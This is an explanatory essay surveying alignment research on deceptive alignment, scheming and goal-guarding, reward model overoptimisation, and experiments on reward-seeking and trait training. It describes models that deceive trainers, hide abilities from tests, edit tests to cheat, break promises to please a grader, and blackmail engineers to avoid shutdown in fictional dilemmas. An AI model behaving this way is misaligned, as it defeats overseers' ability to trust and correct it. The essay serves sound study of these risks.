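Under low path dependence, the order in which a model learns things doesn't affect the result, so Hubinger compares the finished models by simplicity and speed. "Collect coins for ever" is much shorter to specify than everything people want from an assistant, so a preference for simple solutions would favour the deceptive model. That model needs extra reasoning to work out how behaving well serves its goal of collecting coins, so a preference for fast computation would count against it. Hubinger expects simplicity to matter more and concludes that deception is the likely default under either high or low path dependence. The argument for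 the low case seems weaker, because it treats a goal as a separate component that training fills with the shortest description available.

If early training steps affect a model's final goal, developers can inspect its proxy goal and correct it before the model has a reason to hide it. Otherwise, developers have to change which solutions training favours overall.

### When a goal stops changing

Goal crystallisation is the point at which training stops changing a model's goal because the goal no longer affects its reward. Hubinger describes a deceptive model's proxies as having crystallised. Such a model gets the same reward whether it ultimately wants coins, stamps or paperclips, since in each case it does what the developers reward. In symbols:

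d(expected reward) / d(goal) = 0

The gradient is zero in that direction, so updates don't move the model along it. Similarly, the simple network that had learned to recognise cows by their shape had no error left from which to learn about grass. A good goal can also crystallise, as in Hubinger's first route, which ends in a stable model with the intended goal.

Hubinger allows one exception for regularisation, which changes a network's weights for reasons other than reward. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, gives a more important reason to doubt that the gradient would be zero. The argument for crystallisation depends on what he calls clean goal-directedness, in which the goal is separate from the machinery that pursues it, so changing the goal does not affect performance.

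People's values seem to affect how well they do a job. Carlsmith imagines two equally capable applicants for a job on a factory farm. One loves animals and wants to give the wages to animal charities, while the other has no feelings about animals and simply enjoys the work. The animal lover would probably do the job worse, because of distress and hesitation. If a model's values affect its performance in a similar way, its goal still affects its reward, and training keeps putting pressure on the goal. Even a slight effect could add up over a long training run.

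Experiments have shown that language models sometimes change their behaviour during training to protect preferences they acquired earlier, but this doesn't establish that the strategy works. Carlsmith calls the assumption that it works the goal-guarding hypothesis. A model could behave as training rewards in order to keep a goal, and training could still slowly change that goal.

### If the model understands the intended goal first

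The main reply to Hubinger is that order does matter, but he has the order wrong. Pretraining teaches a language model a great deal about instructions, ethics and what people want before it has any lasting goals of its own. Developers also tell the model what they want from the start of fine-tuning. If the model already has a concept of the intended goal when it begins to pursue goals, training can direct it towards that concept, and a separate proxy has no advantage.

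A model's concept of the intended goal doesn't need to be perfect. Suppose a model tries to follow instructions within ethical limits, but misunderstands some of the limits. It has no separate idea of what the developers want, so it can't be pretending. Its mistakes reduce its reward, and correcting them improves the concept and the goal together. But a model whose goal is to make paperclips can become deceptive even with a poor grasp of what developers want, because its goal is already separate from its idea of what they want.

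Both sides expect a model's knowledge to develop faster than its goals. They disagree about what happens to a model that understands what people want but doesn't yet pursue it, and has only short-term goals. Hubinger's third route requires training to make those goals long-term. Critics answer that the early steps towards long-term goals bring no reward.

Suppose that a model gives up one unit of its own goal in each of the next 1,000 training episodes by behaving as developers wish, after which it could gain five extra units per episode. Behaving this way serves its goal only if it cares about more than the next 1,200 episodes. Caring about 101 episodes instead of 100 would therefore not improve its behaviour, and neither would any other small increase below 1,200. Aiming slightly more accurately at the intended goal, however, would raise the reward immediately.

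Situational awareness, the model's knowledge that it is in training and how training affects it, raises the same difficulty. Deception requires both this knowledge and a long-term goal, so training puts little pressure on the model to develop either one for the sake of deception until it has the other.

This is a strong objection to the idea that training would create a long-term goal because such a goal makes a model behave well, but it is weaker if the goal arises for another reason. Developers increasingly want agents that can work on long projects, and the reply assumes only that they will train short-term behaviour first. Models may also acquire situational awareness because it is useful. Højmark and colleagues, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite snapshots of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 from early in training whose output included speculation about what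 a grader would probably check.

### Goals from before and after situational awareness

Carlsmith separates the two origins. He defines an episode as the period whose consequences can directly affect the model's updates. A model rewarded for collecting gold coins within a ten-minute episode might learn to want coins with no time limit. Training neither rewards nor penalises this longer-term goal as long as the behaviour is the same. If the model later understands its training, it may find a reason to do what is rewarded.

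In the other case, the model understands its training first, and training then gives it a long-term goal because that goal motivates it to earn reward. This case is more worrying in one respect, because training would favour any goal that had this effect, whereas only some goals that arise by accident lead to deception.

It also faces the problem that training changes a model in small steps. Carlsmith doubts that a tiny change to someone's synapses could turn a person who mainly wants time with their family into one devoted to the distant future. But he doesn't rule out a similar change in a network, because networks have so many parameters that training often finds improvements nobody anticipated. An intermediate possibility is that one long-term drive among many, such as curiosity, might produce a little strategic behaviour, which training could then strengthen because it earns reward.

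Before a model understands its training, it can't deliberately deceive its trainers, so tests of its goals are easier to trust. Carlsmith suggests that developers shape a model's goals during that period and learn to detect when it ends. The period may be short for a language model, because its pretraining data includes many papers about machine learning, although a model could know how training works without realising that it is being trained.

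Carlsmith's analysis also implies that different goals should show up differently in tests:

| What the model pursues | A test that rewards misbehaviour | A test that penalises misbehaviour | A hard task whose result people can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in the current episode | Misbehaves | Behaves well | Does its best |
| An unintended short-term goal | Misbehaves if that serves the goal | Still misbehaves if that serves the goal | Does its best if that serves the goal |
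| A long-term goal that it is protecting | May behave well to avoid suspicion | Behaves well | May hide its ability |

These are tendencies, and a real model might mix several motives. A model protecting a long-term goal would also lose some reward whenever it held back, which would put its goal at risk if training penalized small losses heavily.

### Pushing a reward model too far

Whatever happens to goals, sustained reward training certainly changes behaviour, including in ways that developers don't want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and optimised policies against the smaller ones. As training went on, the policies' scores from the large model rose and then fell, even while the smaller models' scores kept rising.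 For reinforcement learning, the gain in true reward followed this curve:

gain = d × (α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β depend on the reward model. With α at 1 and β at 0.5, the gain peaks at a KL divergence of about 7.4 and falls back to zero at about 55. Larger reward models allowed more improvement before the decline.

The policies were exploiting the reward models' errors, as in Razin and colleagues' 2025 experiments. This is evidence about their behaviour rather than their goals, because a policy can drift towards answers the reward model overrates without having the reward model's approval as a goal.

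### Whose preferences a model follows

To test whether a model takes account of its grader, researchers need cases in which the grader rewards something other than what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, created such cases by changing what models believed. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

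They trained copies of a model on invented articles, memos and transcripts written as if some claim were true. One copy read that OpenAI's automatic code grader prefers one style of programming and that users prefer another, while a second copy read the reverse. The documents described only these preferences and never showed an AI acting on them, so a model couldn't simply imitate what it had read. The team then measured how often each copy used a given style:

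gap = logit(rate when the grader prefers the style) − logit(rate when the grader prefers the alternative)

The logit of a rate p is log(p / (1 − p)). Logits allow a fair comparison between common and rare styles. A positive gap means the model's behavior agrees with the grader's preference.

The documents had to set two parties against each other. In earlier attempts they mentioned only one party, and models trained to please a different party inferred that it would agree with the one mentioned. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favored a certain style and concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law.

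The main experiment used four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The styles were matters of taste, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law formed six pairs. Testing each pair with three styles in both directions required 36 separately trained copies of each checkpoint. The team tested these copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

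On average, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly than the earlier ones, whichever party the documents set against it. When neither party was the grader, the gap between the two changed comparatively little. A general improvement in absorbing documents, or greater deference to any authority, should have affected those pairs too. The shift towards the grader was clear on short programming problems and a task involving a promise, but the evidence was mixed on two other sets of tasks.

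Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty. In the promise task, a supervisor asks the model to promise not to use an editing tool that it needs to finish its work. The documents for one copy of the model said that the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the documents for the other copy said the opposite. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

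| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Changing the belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by nearly 70 at the late one. The pattern was similar on a second test, in which a model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports. In a transcript the team chose as an illustration, the late model wrote that the leadership objects to broken promises, but that its answers are usually graded on whether the tests pass. It then made the promise and broke it.

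To check the method, the team trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The method also identified two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks where they learned to cheat by editing the tests. Averaged over the three opposing parties, the share of code in the grader's preferred style shifted by 86 percentage points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and by 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 15 and 2 points. The documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned, so training on a narrow trick seems to have made them more attentive to graders in general.

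### Reward-seeking as a goal or a strategy

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning moved o3's behaviour towards whatever the model believed a grader would reward. It also suggests that the late checkpoint did not value honesty for its own sake, since a belief about the grader changed its rate of broken promises from 9% to 87%.

But the experiment can't show that the model ultimately wants reward. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval in itself or uses approval to protect something else. A model with a crystallised wish for coins would follow the grader too. The results are therefore evidence against the model having the intended goal, but they don't show whether it has come to pursue reward or has kept an early goal and learned to follow the grader to protect it. Distinguishing the two would take tests like those in the table above, where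 earning the most reward and protecting a long-term goal require different actions.

The run had no safety training, so the experiment also can't show whether reward pressure erodes a good goal a model learned earlier. One could train a model for honesty, then run the same reinforcement learning to see whether its promises come to depend on the grader. Repeating this with the honesty training at the end would show whether the order mattered.

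The evidence is also limited because it comes from a single run of one model, most of the tasks were short, and models sometimes failed to recall the documents in more complicated settings. The synthetic documents could also favour one party by accident, though that would affect the early and late checkpoints alike. Van der Weij and co-authors' framework is meant to explain changes like this rise.

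### Teaching a model why

If training changes behaviour so readily, developers need to know whether good behaviour carries over to situations that training didn't cover. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic using fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can serve its assigned goal by doing something seriously wrong. In one, the agent can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. In others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

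Claude Sonnet 4 took the wrong action 22% of the time. The researchers gave it further supervised training on several kinds of data:

| Added training data | Size in tokens | Wrong actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with fuller ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million | 3% |
| More data of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
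| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

The second and third rows both show an AI declining to do wrong in scenarios much like the test. For the third, the researchers added an instruction when generating the answers, such as to be open about uncertainty and work within established rules, then removed it before training. In these answers the AI discussed why the action would be wrong, whereas in the second row it often just ignored the opportunity.

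In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only talks it through. The data's success depended heavily on the quality of the answers, each of which Claude had rewritten to fit Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Without that rewriting, the rate of wrong actions was 19%.

A low rate of misbehaviour on the dilemmas could be misleading. Training on similar dilemmas didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score on an older version of those audits. Anthropic trained its released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial dilemmas of this kind. The model almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Direct training had changed the measured behaviour but not whatever produced similar behaviour elsewhere.

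Kutasov and colleagues also tried starting earlier, by training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably. A large set of these, followed by ordinary chat training, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The team then applied reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness to four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had been trained on constitution documents. Those three kept their advantage over the fourth to the end.

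So the models kept what they had learned from text through a later stage of reward, but that reward favoured the same sort of behaviour as the text. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods are no replacement for good reinforcement learning, and they don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where training encourages it. Anthropic similarly acknowledges that its research on automating alignment training did not test whether improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

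Two further results suggest that the good behaviour was partly tied to the character of Claude. In one of the dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. And after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, a gap that remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. The advice data evidently taught something broader than a list of right answers, but if the model had fully adopted the constitution's values as its own goals, changing the AI's name shouldn't have affected its behaviour.

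### Rewarded traits after harmful training

*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), a study done at OpenAI, tested whether rewarding good traits makes a model harder to corrupt. The researchers wrote realistic conversations to test 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, across 12 subject areas. In one, a user asks whether a medical trial that the model cited earlier really exists, and a good answer has to retract the claim. These conversations replaced 5% of the data in an otherwise standard reinforcement learning run. A comparison model started from the same point and was trained for the same amount, but only on standard data.

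The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment, safety and health advice, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It did significantly better, in the statistical sense, on 30 tests and significantly worse on three. When the added conversations were all about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating at programming.

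As a further control, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for being generally helpful and following instructions instead of for the traits. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. Since the prompts were the same, the difference came from what was rewarded.

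The model also refused more often than the comparison model, on 23.9% of the alignment tests' questions compared with 13.2%, and in 2.7% of everyday conversations compared with 1.5%. The extra refusals don't account for the gains, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that neither model refused.

The team first tested whether the improvement would last when prompts told the models to play a harmful role. Playing a bad medical adviser lowered the comparison model's average score on health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trait-trained model's from 0.455 to about 0.336. Playing a helpful medical role raised both models' scores by about 0.09, so the trait-trained model still responded to ordinary instructions.

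The researchers then fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. Narrow training of this kind can make a model misbehave more broadly. The table shows how far scores fell for the trait-trained model and for a model that had no reinforcement learning.

| Test | Fall without reinforcement learning | Fall after training on the traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (health advice) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
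| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for model behaviour | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The harmful training changed the behaviour it targeted almost as much in the trait-trained model as in the other one, but it did much less damage to the trait-trained model's other behaviour. Later training could therefore still change what it directly addressed, but the earlier reward seems to have limited how far the damage spread. Denison and colleagues found that bad behaviour can also persist through later training. When they trained a model to stop gaming easy tasks, some of its tampering remained.

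A reward-seeking model would also score well on tests of alignment if it had learned that graders like honesty and caution, so the model's scores don't establish that it had acquired good goals and kept them. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked for a related problem, that the model might behave well only when it notices a test, by looking at 16 tests built from real user traffic. It did better on 14 of them, but the average gain was 3.6 points, smaller than on the full set. Giving this model the contrasting documents about graders that Højmark's team used would test more directly whether its honesty depends on approval.

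The fine-tuning result also has a weakness, which the team points out. The comparison model had no reinforcement learning, so a long run of ordinary reinforcement learning might have provided the same protection without the traits. The team could have tested this with the model it used as the comparison for the harmful prompts, which had the same amount of standard training.
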